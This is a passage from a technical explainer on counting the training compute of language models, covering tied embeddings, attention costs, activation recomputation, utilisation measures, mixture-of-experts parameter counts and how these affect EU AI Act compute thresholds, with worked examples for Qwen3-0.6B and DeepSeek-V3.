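Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use a single matrix both to embed input tokens and to compute output logits. Tying saves memory but not arithmetic, because training still has to multiply by the matrix for every token. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, Alibaba tied the embeddings in the three smallest dense Qwen3 models and kept them separate in the three largest.

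The total parameter count is therefore the right N for the three smallest models but too high for the three largest. Qwen3-8B, with a hidden size of 4,096, has two vocabulary matrices of about 0.62 billion parameters each, and using its total of 8.2 billion overstates the compute for the weight matrices by about 8 per cent. The "non-embedding" count that many developers publish usually leaves out both matrices, which makes it too low by Vh for both the three smallest and the three largest models.

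The error from leaving out the unembedding shrinks quickly as models grow. Porian and colleagues trained models of 16 sizes with a vocabulary of about 50,000. The unembedding held 94 per cent of the 5 million multiplied parameters in the smallest model and 8 per cent of the 902 million in the largest. In Llama 3.1 405B, it holds 0.5 per cent.

A model can also use its unembedding more than once per token. Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Super and Ultra learn to predict several tokens ahead. Nvidia's calculator adds another multiplication by the unembedding for each extra prediction, even though all the predictions share one matrix. The extra predictions can also reuse a single set of layers, which the calculator counts each time the model runs it. 6ND assumes that each token passes through each parameter exactly once, which is false in both cases.

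### Qwen3-0.6B

Qwen3-0.6B has a small hidden size, a large vocabulary and an unusually long training run, and its total training compute is close to a legal threshold. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 28 layers, 16 query heads, 8 key-value heads, tied embeddings and a vocabulary of 151,669. Alibaba trained the model on about 36 trillion tokens, nearly all of them in sequences of 4,096 tokens. The model's configuration file lists a hidden size of 1,024, a head size of 128 and a feed-forward width of 3,072.

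The attention width is 16 × 128 = 2,048, twice the hidden size. Each layer therefore has 6.3 million attention parameters: 2.1 million each for the query and output matrices, and 1.05 million each for the key and value matrices. Its three feed-forward matrices have another 9.4 million. The 28 layers have 440 million parameters in all, and the vocabulary matrix adds 155 million, for a total of 596 million.

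In training, each token takes:

- 2.64 billion operations for the weight matrices in the layers
- 0.93 billion for the unembedding
- 1.41 billion for causal attention (6 × 28 × 4,096 × 2,048)

This adds up to 4.98 billion operations per token, or 1.79 × 10^23 FLOP for 36 trillion tokens. The table compares this total with the other counts an estimator might use.

| What the estimator counts | Training compute |
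|---|---|
| 6ND with non-embedding parameters | 0.95 × 10^23 |
| 6ND with total parameters | 1.29 × 10^23 |
| Total parameters and causal attention | 1.79 × 10^23 |
| Total parameters and the full attention matrix | 2.30 × 10^23 |

Depending on the convention, the estimate falls below or above 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the European Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. Only the first row falls below it, and that row is wrong because it leaves out a matrix that training multiplies by for every token. A careful estimator would reach the same classification with any of the other three.

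The long-sequence stage changes the estimate little. Alibaba trained all the models on "hundreds of billions" of tokens in sequences of 32,768. At that length, causal attention takes eight times as many operations per token, and all operations together come to about 14.8 billion per token. If this stage had 500 billion tokens, total training compute would rise to 1.84 × 10^23 FLOP.

It is easy to use the hidden size here by mistake instead of the attention width. With h = 1,024, the term 12Lsh gives 1.41 billion operations per token, exactly the causal figure above, because two errors cancel. The hidden size is half the true attention width, and the formula counts twice as many scores as causal attention needs. For a model whose attention width equals its hidden size, the same formula would give twice the causal cost.

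The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) includes a worked example, "Model C", that seems to be this model, although the annex does not name it. Model C has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, and the Commission uses the 6ND rule to calculate 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. It is one of eight examples that the Commission used to justify the threshold of 10^23. Counting the compute for causal attention raises the Commission's estimate by 38 per cent, more than the 30 per cent error that the annex allows providers.

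### Footnote 13

The European Commission limits the 6ND rule to "some dense large language models". Under footnote 13 of the annex, a model counts as large only if its number of parameters is significantly greater than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. According to the footnote, this ensures that the context-dependent compute is negligible.

The test cannot do this, because practically every language model passes it. For a context of 4,096 tokens, the test requires about 341 parameters, and Qwen3-0.6B has 596 million. A model with a billion parameters would fail only if its context were longer than about 12 billion tokens. The smallest model in the study by Kaplan and colleagues has only 768 parameters outside the embeddings, but that is still nine times as many as the test requires for their usual context of 1,024 tokens.

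The footnote seems to have taken its fraction from Kaplan and colleagues, who compare one twelfth of the context length with the hidden size, not with the number of parameters. Their comparison follows from the formula for the standard layer, where causal attention takes s/(12h) times as much compute as the weight matrices, so the two are equal when h is s/12. The attention term is negligible only when the hidden size is far above that point, as it was in most of their models. To keep the error below 5 per cent, h must be at least 1.7 times s. Llama 3.1 405B meets this condition at 8,192 tokens, since its hidden size is twice the sequence length. Qwen3-0.6B does not, because its hidden size is only a quarter of the sequence length.

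The same passage contains a second mistake. The footnote equates 6PD with the "non-embedding compute", while the main text defines P as the total number of parameters. For Qwen3-0.6B, these two readings of P give the estimates in the first two rows of the table above, which fall on either side of 10^23.

This wording comes from the draft that the Commission approved on 18 July 2025. The Commission planned to adopt the guidelines formally once it had translated them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, 2025). A provider who wants to rely on the footnote should check its wording in the versions in the EU's 24 official languages, which the Commission publishes separately.

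### The disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla

Differences in counting also explain part of the gap between the exponents for how the best model size grows with compute, which are 0.73 in Kaplan et al. and 0.5 in Hoffmann et al. (the Chinchilla paper). With ten times as much compute, the Kaplan exponent implies a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much data, while the Chinchilla exponent implies increasing both about 3.2 times. The Kaplan result influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which were too large for their training data according to the Chinchilla result.

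In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attribute much of the gap to the vocabulary parameters that Kaplan and colleagues left out. Doubling both the width and the depth of a model multiplies the parameters in its layers by eight but those in its vocabulary matrices by only two. The vocabulary's share of the parameters therefore shrinks as models grow, from most of a small model to very little of a large one. With the model shapes in the Chinchilla paper, the layers and the vocabulary matrices are equal in size at about 10 million parameters each.

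Leaving out the vocabulary parameters makes small models look much smaller than they are, so model size seems to grow faster than it does. From the smallest to the largest model that Porian and colleagues trained, the number of parameters used in matrix multiplications grows 174-fold. Without the unembedding, it seems to grow about 2,500-fold. The omission also distorts the compute figures, but not enough to cancel the error in the exponent.

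Pearce and Song tested their explanation in two ways. They first used the Chinchilla paper's loss formula to simulate 20 models in the size range that Kaplan and colleagues had studied, counting only non-embedding parameters. The exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78, depending on which published constants they used. They then trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.49 when they counted total parameters and 0.74 when they counted only non-embedding parameters.

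The experiment shows the counting effect clearly but probably exaggerates its importance, because the models consist largely of vocabulary parameters. With a vocabulary of 50,257, even a hidden size of 16 puts 0.8 million parameters in the vocabulary matrix.

Porian and colleagues worked at a larger scale, with more than 900 training runs. They reproduced the Kaplan set-up on two datasets and then changed one thing at a time. Their starting exponent is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally measured 0.88, then lowered it to 0.73 with a theoretical adjustment for batch size.

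| Set-up | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Unembedding counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warm-up as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Batch size and learning rate tuned, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Warm-up is the initial period of training in which the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, gradually rises. In the Kaplan set-up it lasted so long that small models had barely finished it when they reached their compute budget. Counting the unembedding closed between 38 and 48 per cent of the gap, more than any other single correction, but more than half of the gap came from how the two groups trained their models.

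The two papers recommend different values of N. Pearce and Song advise researchers to use total parameters, partly because the embedding learns meaningful properties of language. That is a reason to include the embedding when predicting a model's performance. For counting operations, the definition Porian and colleagues use is better because it excludes the embedding lookup.

Leaving out attention had much less effect on the exponent. Porian and colleagues repeated their analysis with an effective model size, N + Lsh, which makes 6ND include causal attention. This increased the effective size of their models by 10 to 21 per cent, but the exponents hardly changed because the increase was similar at every size. An omission that has little effect on a scaling law can still matter for a legal threshold, which depends on the absolute amount of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues included attention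 in two of their three methods but seem to have used plain 6ND in the third.

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024) avoids choosing which parameters to count in N. It replaces 6N with the number of operations per token, 72Lh² + 12Lsh, and multiplies this by D to get training compute. According to Porian and colleagues, DeepSeek compared this measure with two parameter counts and found that it best predicted the loss of large models. But the measure leaves out the unembedding and counts the full attention matrix. With the actual matrix shapes of Qwen3-0.6B, it gives 1.97 × 10^23 FLOP, 10 per cent above the causal count, because the extra attention adds more operations than the missing unembedding removes. Adding 6hV to the operations per token and halving the attention term corrects both errors.

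## How activation checkpointing adds a forward pass

The counts so far include only the operations that training mathematically requires. Chips often perform more, because they don't have enough memory for everything the backward pass needs. Developers therefore discard some results of the forward pass and compute them again later, a technique known as activation checkpointing or activation recomputation. At its fullest it turns 6ND into about 8ND, an increase of a third. (These checkpoints have nothing to do with the saved copies of a model that developers also call checkpoints.)

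### What the backward pass needs

The gradient for a weight matrix depends on the token vectors that entered the matrix in the forward pass, so the software has to keep those vectors until the backward pass reaches that matrix. It also has to keep the queries and keys used in attention, because the gradient for each depends on the other. These stored intermediate results are called activations. The first layer's activations stay in memory longest, because the backward pass reaches that layer last.

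Korthikanti and colleagues added up the activations of a standard layer. If the model processes B sequences at once and stores most numbers in two bytes, each layer needs

Bsh (34 + 5ns/h) bytes,

where n is the number of attention heads. Of the 34, the attention block accounts for 11, the feed-forward block for 19 and the normalisations for 4. The other term comes from the attention scores. Each head has its own s-by-s matrix of scores, and the layer keeps five bytes per score: two for the output of the softmax, one to record which scores the software randomly set to zero (a training method called dropout), and two for the scores that remain.

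For GPT-3, 5ns/h is 80, so the activations for one sequence of 2,048 tokens take 2.9 GB per layer, or 275 GB for all 96 layers. The Nvidia A100 chips in the experiments had 80 GB each. Splitting the model across chips helps, but the parameters, gradients and optimiser state also need memory.

Activations can also take more memory than parameters in larger models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes Nvidia's training software, gives about 5,575 GB for the activations of Llama 3.1 405B on one sequence of 8,000 tokens, and 810 GB for its parameters. By the formula above, about 90 per cent of the activation memory would be attention scores, which newer software avoids storing. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, activations take 131 of the 199.5 GB that each chip would need when training on 256 chips.

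### Keeping only some of the results

In *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016) applied checkpointing to neural networks in general. The technique came from automatic differentiation, the field that studies how software computes gradients. Suppose a network has 100 equal layers. The software divides them into 10 segments of 10 layers and stores only the output of each segment during the forward pass. The backward pass starts with the last segment. The software runs those 10 layers forward again from the stored output of the previous segment, computes their gradients, and discards the recomputed layer outputs. It then repeats these steps for each earlier segment in turn.

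At any time, the software holds 10 segment outputs and the results of 10 layers, or about 20 layers' worth instead of 100. With n layers in k segments, memory use is proportional to n/k + k. The sum is smallest when k is √n, where it equals 2√n. In an experiment with a 1,000-layer image-recognition network, memory use fell from 48 GB to 7 GB.

Checkpointing adds one forward pass, however many segments the network is divided into. Chen and colleagues also showed that applying the method again within each segment can reduce memory to roughly log₂ n, but this takes about log₂ n forward passes, and they did not expect it to be commonly used.

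Transformers usually have more checkpoints than the square-root rule suggests, because a layer's input is much smaller than its other activations (a ratio of 1 to 57 in GPT-3). *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, by Narayanan and colleagues, takes this ratio into account and finds that one checkpoint every one or two layers is usually best. Storing only the layer inputs would reduce GPT-3's activations for one sequence from 275 GB to 4.8 GB, plus the full activations of the layer the software is recomputing.

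### From 6ND to 8ND

Full recomputation runs every layer forward twice and backward once. This raises the compute from three forward-pass equivalents to four, or from six operations per parameter per token to eight.

The exact formula follows from the forward cost of one layer, 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h. Multiplying by four gives 96Bsh² + 16Bs²h, or 96Bsh²(1 + s/6h). The unembedding still takes only 6BshV, so for L layers the total is

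FLOP per batch = 96BLsh² (1 + s/6h + V/16Lh).

The vocabulary term has 16 instead of the earlier formula's 12 because the leading term is now a third larger, while the cost of the unembedding has not changed. Narayanan and colleagues do not explain why they don't recompute the unembedding, but there is little to gain from doing so because it is the last step of the forward pass and the first that the backward pass needs. The software would have to recompute the results almost immediately after discarding them.

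For GPT-3, 8ND gives 4.20 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 3.15 × 10^23 from 6ND. The full formula gives 4.30 × 10^23 with recomputation and 3.23 × 10^23 without it. The factor of eight is slightly too high for models with large vocabularies, because the unembedding is not recomputed. In Qwen3-0.6B, the unembedding holds about a quarter of the parameters, so full recomputation of the layers would bring the compute for the weight matrices to about 7.5ND.

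Predicting how long a run will take requires the larger count if the measured speed includes the repeated work. Narayanan and colleagues measured 140 trillion operations per second on each A100 and calculated that 1,024 of them would need 34 days to train GPT-3. Dividing 6ND by their combined speed would give 25 days, which is too short because a quarter of the measured operations were recomputation.

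### Recomputing only the cheap parts

A developer can save much of the memory without repeating a full forward pass. Chen and colleagues already suggested discarding results that take little computation and keeping those that take more. Korthikanti and colleagues applied this idea to transformers as selective recomputation. Their software stores the queries, keys and values but discards everything between them and the output of the attention heads. In the backward pass, it recomputes the scores, the softmax, the dropout and the weighted sum.

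These steps produce the 5ns/h term, which is 70 per cent of GPT-3's activation memory, but they take few operations. Recomputing the scores and the weighted sum adds 4Bs²h FLOP per layer. For GPT-3, this raises the total by 0.9 per cent, from 3.23 to 3.26 × 10^23 FLOP.

The paper itself gives 2.7 per cent, apparently because of a mistake in its formula. It states the extra cost correctly as 4Bs²h per layer, but the formula for the total replaces s/6h with s/3h, which adds 12Bs²h, the cost of a forward and a backward pass together. The correct term is 2s/9h. The error does not affect the paper's timings, which for one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model were:

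| Recomputation | Forward, ms | Backward, ms | Total, ms | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 11.9 | 19.6 | |
| Full | 7.7 | 19.5 | 27.2 | 39% |
| Selective | 7.7 | 13.2 | 20.9 | 7% |
| Selective, with sequence parallelism | 7.2 | 13.1 | 20.3 | 4% |

Full recomputation added 39 per cent to the time rather than 33 because the backward pass on these chips took less than twice as long as the forward pass. Sequence parallelism, which the same paper introduced, divides some activations among chips that would otherwise each hold a copy. Combined with selective recomputation, it reduced activation memory to less than a fifth of the baseline. Full recomputation reduced it to a tenth, but whole models of 22 billion to a trillion parameters trained 29 to 32 per cent faster with the two new methods.

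### What recent developers recompute

Checkpointing is still common. *TapeSAC* (2026), which describes a tool for choosing what to recompute, calls checkpointing necessary even when developers use every standard way of dividing a model among chips. But many developers now recompute only a small part of the forward pass.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes recomputing all the normalisations and the matrix multiplications that expand compressed queries, keys and values to full size, with "minor overhead". For *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek built software that lets a programmer mark individual results to discard, then finds the smallest set of operations that can restore each one. In the connections between layers, DeepSeek recomputed most of the vectors passed from layer to layer and the normalised inputs, but avoided repeating compute-intensive operations.

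By Nvidia's figures, recomputing the expansion matrices, the normalisations and the simple functions in the feed-forward blocks saves 42.4 GB per chip in the DeepSeek-V3 configuration above. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that such fine-grained recomputation adds less than 5 per cent to the computation. Full recomputation adds about 33 per cent, and in a mixture-of-experts model it also repeats the communication that sends tokens to experts on other chips. Some ways of saving memory, such as storing activations in 8 bits or moving them temporarily to the host computer's memory, add almost no arithmetic.

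Which activations are worth keeping depends on the sequence length and the attention software. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models that process video and other data for robotics, describes keeping the outputs of attention, which Korthikanti and colleagues would have recomputed. With this choice, one of the models trained 13 per cent faster than with full recomputation. The two choices are compatible because the score matrices take a great deal of memory, while the output of attention is only one vector per token and takes a lot of compute to reproduce when sequences are long.

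Some large models still use full recomputation. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes Ling 2.0, a family of models with up to a trillion parameters, and reports that full recomputation allowed larger models to fit "at a 25% compute cost". This figure is probably the extra forward pass (2ND) as a share of the 8ND total, while others put the same pass at 33 per cent because they compare it with the original 6ND. The Ling team then stopped the second forward pass before the last matrix in each expert, which sped up training of the larger models by about 7 per cent. Knowing only that a developer used checkpointing is therefore not enough to assume 8ND.

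### Two measures of utilisation

Developers often report what share of the chips' peak speed they achieved, and the share depends on whether they count recomputation. Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model introduced a measure that leaves it out, model FLOP utilisation (MFU), and distinguished it from hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU), which includes it:

- MFU = operations the model needs ÷ (seconds × chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip)
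- HFU = operations the chips perform ÷ (seconds × chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip)

Korthikanti and colleagues report the figures needed to calculate both for a model of GPT-3's size. They used 64 A100s, each with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, and batches of 64 sequences of 2,048 tokens. With a vocabulary of 51,200, the model needs 1.41 × 10^17 FLOP per batch. The table compares full recomputation with the selective method and sequence parallelism, using the corrected count for selective recomputation.

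| | Full | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per batch | 18.13 | 13.75 |
| FLOP the model needs | 1.41 × 10^17 | 1.41 × 10^17 |
| FLOP the chips perform | 1.88 × 10^17 | 1.42 × 10^17 |
| MFU | 39.0% | 51.4% |
| HFU | 51.9% | 51.8% |

The paper gives an HFU of 52.8 per cent for the selective run, a percentage point too high because of the mistake in its formula. By the corrected count, the chips performed operations at almost exactly the same rate in both runs. The selective run was faster because it repeated less work, and only MFU reflects that improvement.

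Older papers don't always specify whether they report HFU or MFU. In 2021, before either term existed, Narayanan and colleagues reported 52 per cent of peak for a trillion-parameter model. Their count includes full recomputation, so this figure is an HFU, and the MFU was about 39 per cent.

Current training software generally reports MFU. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) uses the convention of TorchTitan, a widely used training library. This convention excludes recomputation but counts the full attention matrix. For the paper's 8-billion-parameter model and sequences of 8,192 tokens, counting only causal attention would lower the MFU by about a ninth.

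### Whether the law counts recomputation

The AI Act's definition of cumulative training compute could include recomputation, since the repeated steps are floating-point operations performed during training. But the European Commission's guidelines list "recomputation of activations to save memory" among the compute that providers need not count. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base enforcement on them. It also warns that the list may change as technology evolves.

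Excluding recomputation makes sense for a measure meant to indicate what a model can do. Recomputed activations are identical to the originals, so recomputing them doesn't improve the model. If the law counted recomputation, a developer with little memory per chip could exceed a threshold while another developer trained an identical model and stayed below it.

Counting recomputation can put a model over the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP if its count without recomputation is between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in this range, at 9.7 × 10^24 by the 6ND rule with active parameters. Full recomputation would raise its count to 1.29 × 10^25. DeepSeek recomputed much less than that, but even an extra 5 per cent would give 1.02 × 10^25.

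The Commission's current guidelines permit an error of 30 per cent, measured as a percentage of the reported estimate. A provider who reports 6ND when the right figure is 8ND exceeds this margin, because the difference is 33 per cent of the reported figure. A provider who wrongly includes full recomputation, and so reports 8ND instead of 6ND, is off by only 25 per cent and stays within the margin if the rest of the estimate is accurate.

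This mistake is easy to make with the Commission's hardware method, because its formula uses "GPU utilisation" without specifying MFU or HFU. The figure must be MFU for the estimate to exclude recomputation. In one of its examples, Model H, the Commission assumes 50 per cent utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If that 50 per cent were an HFU with full recomputation, the count without recomputation would be about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

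California's SB 53 sets a threshold of 10^26 operations that covers the original training run and later fine-tuning, but its definition does not mention recomputation. A developer with a count of 8 × 10^25 FLOP without recomputation would reach about 1.07 × 10^26 with full recomputation, and would have to decide whether the model is covered.

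## Counting mixture-of-experts models

For a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, the N in 6ND must be the number of active parameters, meaning those that each token passes through. For DeepSeek-V3, counting total parameters instead would raise the estimate 18-fold, from 3.3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and incorrectly place the model above the EU's threshold of 10^25. Counting only active parameters still underestimates compute, because attention takes a larger share of the compute in an MoE model than in a dense model of similar total size.

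### How a token reaches its experts

An MoE layer has an ordinary attention block, but it has many separate feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. A small matrix called the router holds one vector for each expert. Multiplying a token's vector by this matrix gives a score for each expert, and the token goes to the k experts with the highest scores.

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.3, and k is 2. The first and third experts process the token, and the other two do no computation for it. DeepSeek-V3 divides each of the two selected scores by their sum to get weights of 0.6 and 0.4, then takes the weighted sum of the two experts' outputs. Each MoE layer has its own experts and uses its own router to select among them. Many recent models also have shared experts, which process every token.

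Google developed much of this design. GShard (Lepikhin and colleagues, 2020) used it in a translation transformer with 600 billion parameters that sent each token to at most two experts per layer. Switch Transformers (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) simplified the routing to one expert per token and reached 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek's models use a larger number of smaller experts.

The factor of six still holds for the active parameters. An expert performs no forward or backward computation for tokens that are not routed to it. Only the optimiser processes all the parameters, and its share of the compute remains negligible. DeepSeek-V3's full batches had about 63 million tokens, of which an average routed expert processed about 2 million. Each of that expert's parameters therefore took part in about 12 million operations per update, compared with perhaps a few dozen for the optimiser.

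### The formula for one layer

Take a layer with E routed experts and S shared experts, all with the same width f. If each expert has three matrices, as in most current models, the layer's feed-forward parameters are:

- active: 3hf(k + S) + Eh
- total: 3hf(E + S) + Eh

Training takes six operations per token for each active parameter. The term Eh counts the router's parameters, and it appears in full on both lines because the router scores all the experts for every token.

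Adding experts therefore greatly increases the total parameter count but adds very little compute. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) says that this Korean model has 256 routed experts, up from 192 in its predecessor, while the active parameters stayed at 33 billion. With a hidden size of 7,168 and an expert width of 2,048, the 64 extra experts add 2.8 billion parameters to each MoE layer. Only the 0.46 million of these in the router are active for every token.

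The formula needs adjusting for some models, such as the Indian-language model described in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026). Its experts have two matrices instead of three, and each shared expert is twice as wide as a routed one. Each of its 23 MoE layers has 128 routed experts with 10 million parameters each and a shared expert with 20 million. A token uses six routed experts and the shared one, so 1.8 billion of the 29.8 billion expert parameters are active.

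The same paper counts 3.31 billion active parameters in the whole model without the input embedding, which is Nvidia's convention, and 3.75 billion with it. The first figure is correct for 6ND because the embedding is only a lookup. Using the second would overstate the compute for the weight matrices by 13 per cent. The embedding is only 1.4 per cent of this model's total parameters, but it is a much larger share of the active ones.

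Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, needs a different correction. The model's description on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and a hidden size of 7,168. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the shared experts use this full width, but the routed experts work on compressed vectors of 3,584 numbers. Each of the 92 MoE layers has 896 routed experts of width 3,072. Using the compressed size, the routed experts have 2.72 trillion parameters in total, which fits the published figure. Using the hidden size would give 5.4 trillion. Comparing the result with the developer's total is an easy way to catch this kind of mistake.

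### Rebuilding DeepSeek-V3's parameters

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives all the inputs for the calculation except the width of the dense feed-forward blocks and the exact vocabulary size, which are in *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025). The model has 61 layers and a hidden size of 7,168. The first three layers have dense feed-forward blocks, and the other 58 each have 256 routed experts and one shared expert, all with a width of 2,048. In each of these 58 layers, every token goes to eight routed experts and the shared one.

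One expert has 3 × 7,168 × 2,048 = 44.0 million parameters. The nine experts that process a token have 396 million together, and all 257 in a layer have 11.3 billion. The dense blocks in the first three layers are 18,432 numbers wide, nine times the width of an expert, so each token takes as much feed-forward arithmetic in a dense layer as in an MoE layer.

The attention block compresses queries, keys and values to save memory, so its parameter count does not follow the standard 4h². *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* gives 187.1 million parameters per layer for attention, and a vocabulary of 129,280 items with separate matrices for the embedding and unembedding. Putting these together gives:

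| Component | Total parameters | Used in multiplications for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Dense feed-forward blocks, 3 layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Experts, 58 layers | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Routers, 58 layers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Unembedding | 0.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Input embedding | 0.9 billion | none |
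| Sum | 671.0 billion | 36.6 billion |

These sums match DeepSeek's published figures of 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters. The experts account for 98 per cent of the total parameters but only 63 per cent of the active ones.

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. With 37 billion active parameters, 6ND gives 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP, and with the more precise count of 36.6 billion it gives 3.25 × 10^24. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 5.96 × 10^25, more than the compute for Llama 3.1 405B.

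*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP using a simplified model of training compute. This is 12 per cent below the 6ND estimate with 37 billion active parameters, and further below a count that includes attention.

### Attention in a sparse model

Sending each token to only a few experts reduces the feed-forward compute but not the attention compute that depends on context length, because every token still attends to earlier tokens in all 61 layers.

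Each of DeepSeek-V3's 128 attention heads uses queries and keys with 192 dimensions, 64 of which encode position, and values with 128 dimensions. Computing the scores uses the 192 dimensions and mixing the values uses the 128, so the estimate can use the average, 160, for both steps. The attention width is then 128 × 160 = 20,480, nearly three times the hidden size. With the causal convention and 4,096-token sequences, training takes 6 × 61 × 4,096 × 20,480 = 30.7 billion attention operations per token.

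DeepSeek-V3's weight matrices take 219.7 billion operations per token, so attention adds 14 per cent. For Llama 3.1 405B at the same sequence length, it adds 2 per cent. The percentage is higher for DeepSeek-V3 because it has one eleventh as many active parameters but still needs about 60 per cent as many attention operations per token. If all 671 billion of its parameters were active, attention would add less than 1 per cent. Using the hidden size instead of the attention width would give 5 per cent rather than 14.

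DeepSeek packed several documents into each sequence but did not block attention between them, so 4,096 is the right length for full sequences and needs no further reduction for packing.

The weight matrices and attention together take 250.4 billion operations per token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a later DeepSeek paper on hardware, puts the training compute at about 250 billion operations per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens. The paper also gives the speed of each chip under both attention conventions, 385 trillion FLOP/s with causal attention and 432 trillion with the full matrix. The ratio of 1.12 matches the count above, since the full matrix would raise 250 billion operations to 281 billion.

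The paper's figures for other models agree less consistently. It gives 155 billion operations per token for the older DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, and the same method gives about 156 billion. It gives 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B, 1 per cent below the causal count. But its figure of 394 billion for a dense 72-billion-parameter Qwen model seems too low, because six operations per parameter already come to 432 billion.

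### Multi-token prediction and longer sequences

DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict one additional token at each position. A separate module joins the main model's output vector with the embedding of the next token and multiplies the combined vector by a projection matrix. The result passes through one more transformer layer and then the same unembedding that the main prediction uses.

The extra layer uses about 585 million parameters per token, the projection 103 million and the second use of the unembedding 927 million. Including attention in the extra layer, the module takes 10.2 billion operations per token, or 4 per cent of the compute for the main model. Neither the published parameter counts nor the figure of 250 billion operations includes the module. DeepSeek can discard it when the model is in use, but its operations belong in the training total because the module's purpose was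 to improve the main model during training.

After the main run, DeepSeek trained on longer sequences in two stages of 1,000 updates each. The first stage used batches of 1,920 sequences of up to 32,768 tokens, and the second used batches of 480 sequences of up to 131,072 tokens. If every sequence was full length, each stage had about 63 billion tokens. In the second stage, causal attention takes about 980 billion operations per token, more than four times as many as the weight matrices. The two stages add less than 1 per cent to the number of tokens but nearly 3 per cent to the compute.

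| Part of the count | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices, 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.25 × 10^24 |
| Causal attention | 0.45 × 10^24 |
| Multi-token prediction | 0.15 × 10^24 |
| Stages with longer sequences | 0.10 × 10^24 |
| Sum | 3.96 × 10^24 |

The sum is 21 per cent above the 6ND estimate with 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is still at only two fifths of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so these corrections don't change its classification. They could easily change the classification of a model with 6ND just below the threshold.

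### Capacity limits and uneven routing

Routers naturally send far more tokens to some experts than to others, which is a problem because developers usually place different experts on different chips.

Earlier MoE models dealt with varying numbers of tokens per expert by giving each expert a fixed number of slots. In a batch of 1,024 tokens, with eight experts and one expert per token, each expert receives 128 tokens on average. A capacity factor of 1.25 gives each expert 160 slots. If the router sends 200 tokens to the same expert, 40 of them skip the expert computation in that layer. An expert with 90 tokens has 70 empty slots, which the software fills with zeros so that all the matrices have the same size.

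The chips in this example process 1,280 slots, 25 per cent more than the 1,024 tokens, but the model needs fewer than 1,024 expert passes because some tokens were dropped. Using 6ND with active parameters therefore slightly overstates the operations the model needs and understates those the chips perform. Padding, like activation recomputation, raises hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) but not model FLOP utilisation (MFU). It adds operations only in the experts, so in a model like DeepSeek-V3, where experts hold 63 per cent of the active parameters, 25 per cent more slots would mean at most 16 per cent more operations in the weight matrices.

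DeepSeek-V3 dropped no tokens. DeepSeek added a bias to each expert's score. After each update, it lowered the bias slightly if the expert had been overloaded and raised it if the expert had received too few tokens. The bias affects only which experts a token goes to, not how the layer weights their outputs.

Without capacity limits, uneven routing does not change the number of operations, because each token still goes to exactly k experts. It does increase the time, because the other chips have to wait for the busiest one. A common measure of the imbalance is MaxVio, which *Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as the busiest expert's load divided by the average load, minus one. A MaxVio of 0.5 means that the busiest expert received 50 per cent more tokens than average. If every chip held a single expert, the expert computation would then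 take about 50 per cent longer than with perfect balance. With several experts per chip, the delay is usually smaller because busier and less busy experts on the same chip partly offset each other.

Moving tokens between chips also takes time but adds no operations. In DeepSeek-V3's training, communication would have taken about as long as computation, so DeepSeek wrote software to do both at once. The software used 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for communication instead of arithmetic. According to Neurohive, Kimi K3's training software balances the load exactly by copying some experts to other chips. The copies take up memory, but the same number of experts still process each token.

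An estimate based on parameters and tokens can therefore ignore imbalance and communication. Both lower the share of peak speed that chips achieve, so an estimate based on chips and hours must account for them.

### Newer open models

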